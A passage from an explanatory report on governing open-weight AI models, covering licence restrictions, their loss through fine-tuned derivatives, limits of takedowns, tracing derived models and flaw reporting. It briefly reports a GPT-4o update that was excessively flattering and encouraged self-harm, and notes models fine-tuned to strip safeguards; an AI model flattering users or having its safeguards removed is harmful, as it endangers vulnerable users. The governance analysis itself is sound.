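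The restriction exists partly because some of Steerling's training data is synthetic text generated by other companies' models, which have their own terms.

Other projects have similar problems. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Kurdish speech models built from F5-TTS, which has permissively licensed code but weights restricted to non-commercial use. Another project converts the Kurdish models to half precision, which stores each weight in less memory. Someone reading the licence literally might call this a modification, though most engineers wouldn't. The developer leaves users to work out what the terms allow.

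Many developers avoid such uncertainty by choosing a standard permissive licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 leading models had one, most often Apache 2.0. Another 17.8% had custom licences with an acceptable use policy, and Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate policy. If developers add a ban on weapons work to Apache 2.0, the resulting licence is no longer open source under the usual definition, which forbids restrictions on fields of use.

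Releasing the weights under Apache 2.0 would make them easier to use and could qualify a larger successor for the EU exemption, but Guide Labs would give up any contractual limits on use. It would also need to be sure that the licences on its training data allowed such a release.

### Do restrictions carry over to derived models?

A use restriction protects little if it disappears when somebody fine-tunes the model. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) examined 908,449 models with a known parent or descendant and found at least one compliance risk or conflict between licence labels in 55.46% of them. Some developers had relabelled models derived from Meta's Llama 3 as Apache 2.0, which drops Meta's restrictions. Half of the models derived from Gemma, or from models with a licence listed only as "other", had lost their licence information after a single step of derivation.

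The 55.46% includes models with missing or unclear information, and some fields may have been left blank through carelessness, so it isn't the share of developers who broke a licence. The original terms may still apply legally even when the label is wrong. But most people downloading a model will rely on the label, so a restriction has little practical effect once the label omits it.

Licence terms also get lost between datasets, models and the software that uses them. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced these connections across Hugging Face and GitHub, and found that 32,901 supply chains, 37.5% of those in this part of the analysis, dropped at least one category of licence condition. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the standard metadata, so anyone checking a chain often can't use the metadata to trace a model back to its datasets.

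Hosting sites could fix part of this by showing the licences of a model's parent and training data next to its own, with a warning when they conflict, as *Don't Trust the Label* recommends. Guide Labs could help by correcting its table and listing its datasets in the metadata. These steps would mostly help honest users, since a licence won't deter someone who plans to commit a crime with a model.

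### Taking a model down

If Guide Labs discovered that Steerling-8B was much more dangerous than it had thought, the company and the hosting sites could take down the public copies but not the private ones. In the EU, the AI Office can also order the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show the limits of withdrawing a model. In 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

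Modified copies make removal harder still. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A hosting site that removes the original also has to find these versions, which may have new names and no link to the original. If it deletes every derivative, it will also remove harmless medical and translation models built on the same base. People can then upload the deleted files to a site in another country.

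### Tracing derived models

The easiest way to find a derivative is to read its metadata, where an uploader can name the model they started from. This works when uploaders are honest and careful. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* used these declarations to map family trees through five generations, but left out models merged from several parents because they don't fit in a single line of descent.

When a model's metadata is missing, researchers can compare the model with others to fill in the gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) does this with fingerprints of the models. It also checks each family of related models for licence conflicts, such as a model whose licence omits its parent's ban on harmful uses. A match is evidence that two models are related, but a platform should probably ask a person to check it before deleting anything.

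Steerling-8B would be easier to trace than most models because its concept directions are distinctive. An investigator could compare them with those in a suspected copy. Someone trying to hide the copy's origin could delete the concept module without changing ordinary output, but the rest of the weights would still resemble the original. Training a new model on Steerling's outputs would hide the origin better but cost much more.

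Tracing only works on models that investigators can find. If a criminal group keeps its modified copy on its own computers, investigators have no file to compare, and text from the model may not show where it came from.

### Reporting flaws and publishing fixes

A developer that can't see how people use its model depends on them to report problems. It can make reporting easier by giving a contact for security reports, saying how quickly it will respond and keeping a public list of known flaws. Gao reports that the EU has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models. These channels are for possible breaches of the law, so they won't handle most ordinary faults in a small model.

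As with the Firefox fixes, a public description of a flaw also helps attackers. A company that hosts its model can fix the flaw before publishing the details, but the developer of an open-weight model has to tell everyone who might need the fix.

Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can cause many products to fail in the same way at once. Even so, companies may be slow to adopt a corrected version, because those that fine-tuned the old one may need to repeat their training on the new one and test the result. A hospital with a working product may reasonably hesitate to replace it, and a small business may have nobody left who knows how its product was built.

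Labelled concepts could make some repairs easier. If Guide Labs found that a concept had a misleading name, it could publish a corrected list without changing the weights. If it found that suppressing a certain concept reduced dangerous medical advice, it could send users a small settings file instead of a new 8-billion-parameter model. Companies with fine-tuned copies would still need to test the settings on their own versions.
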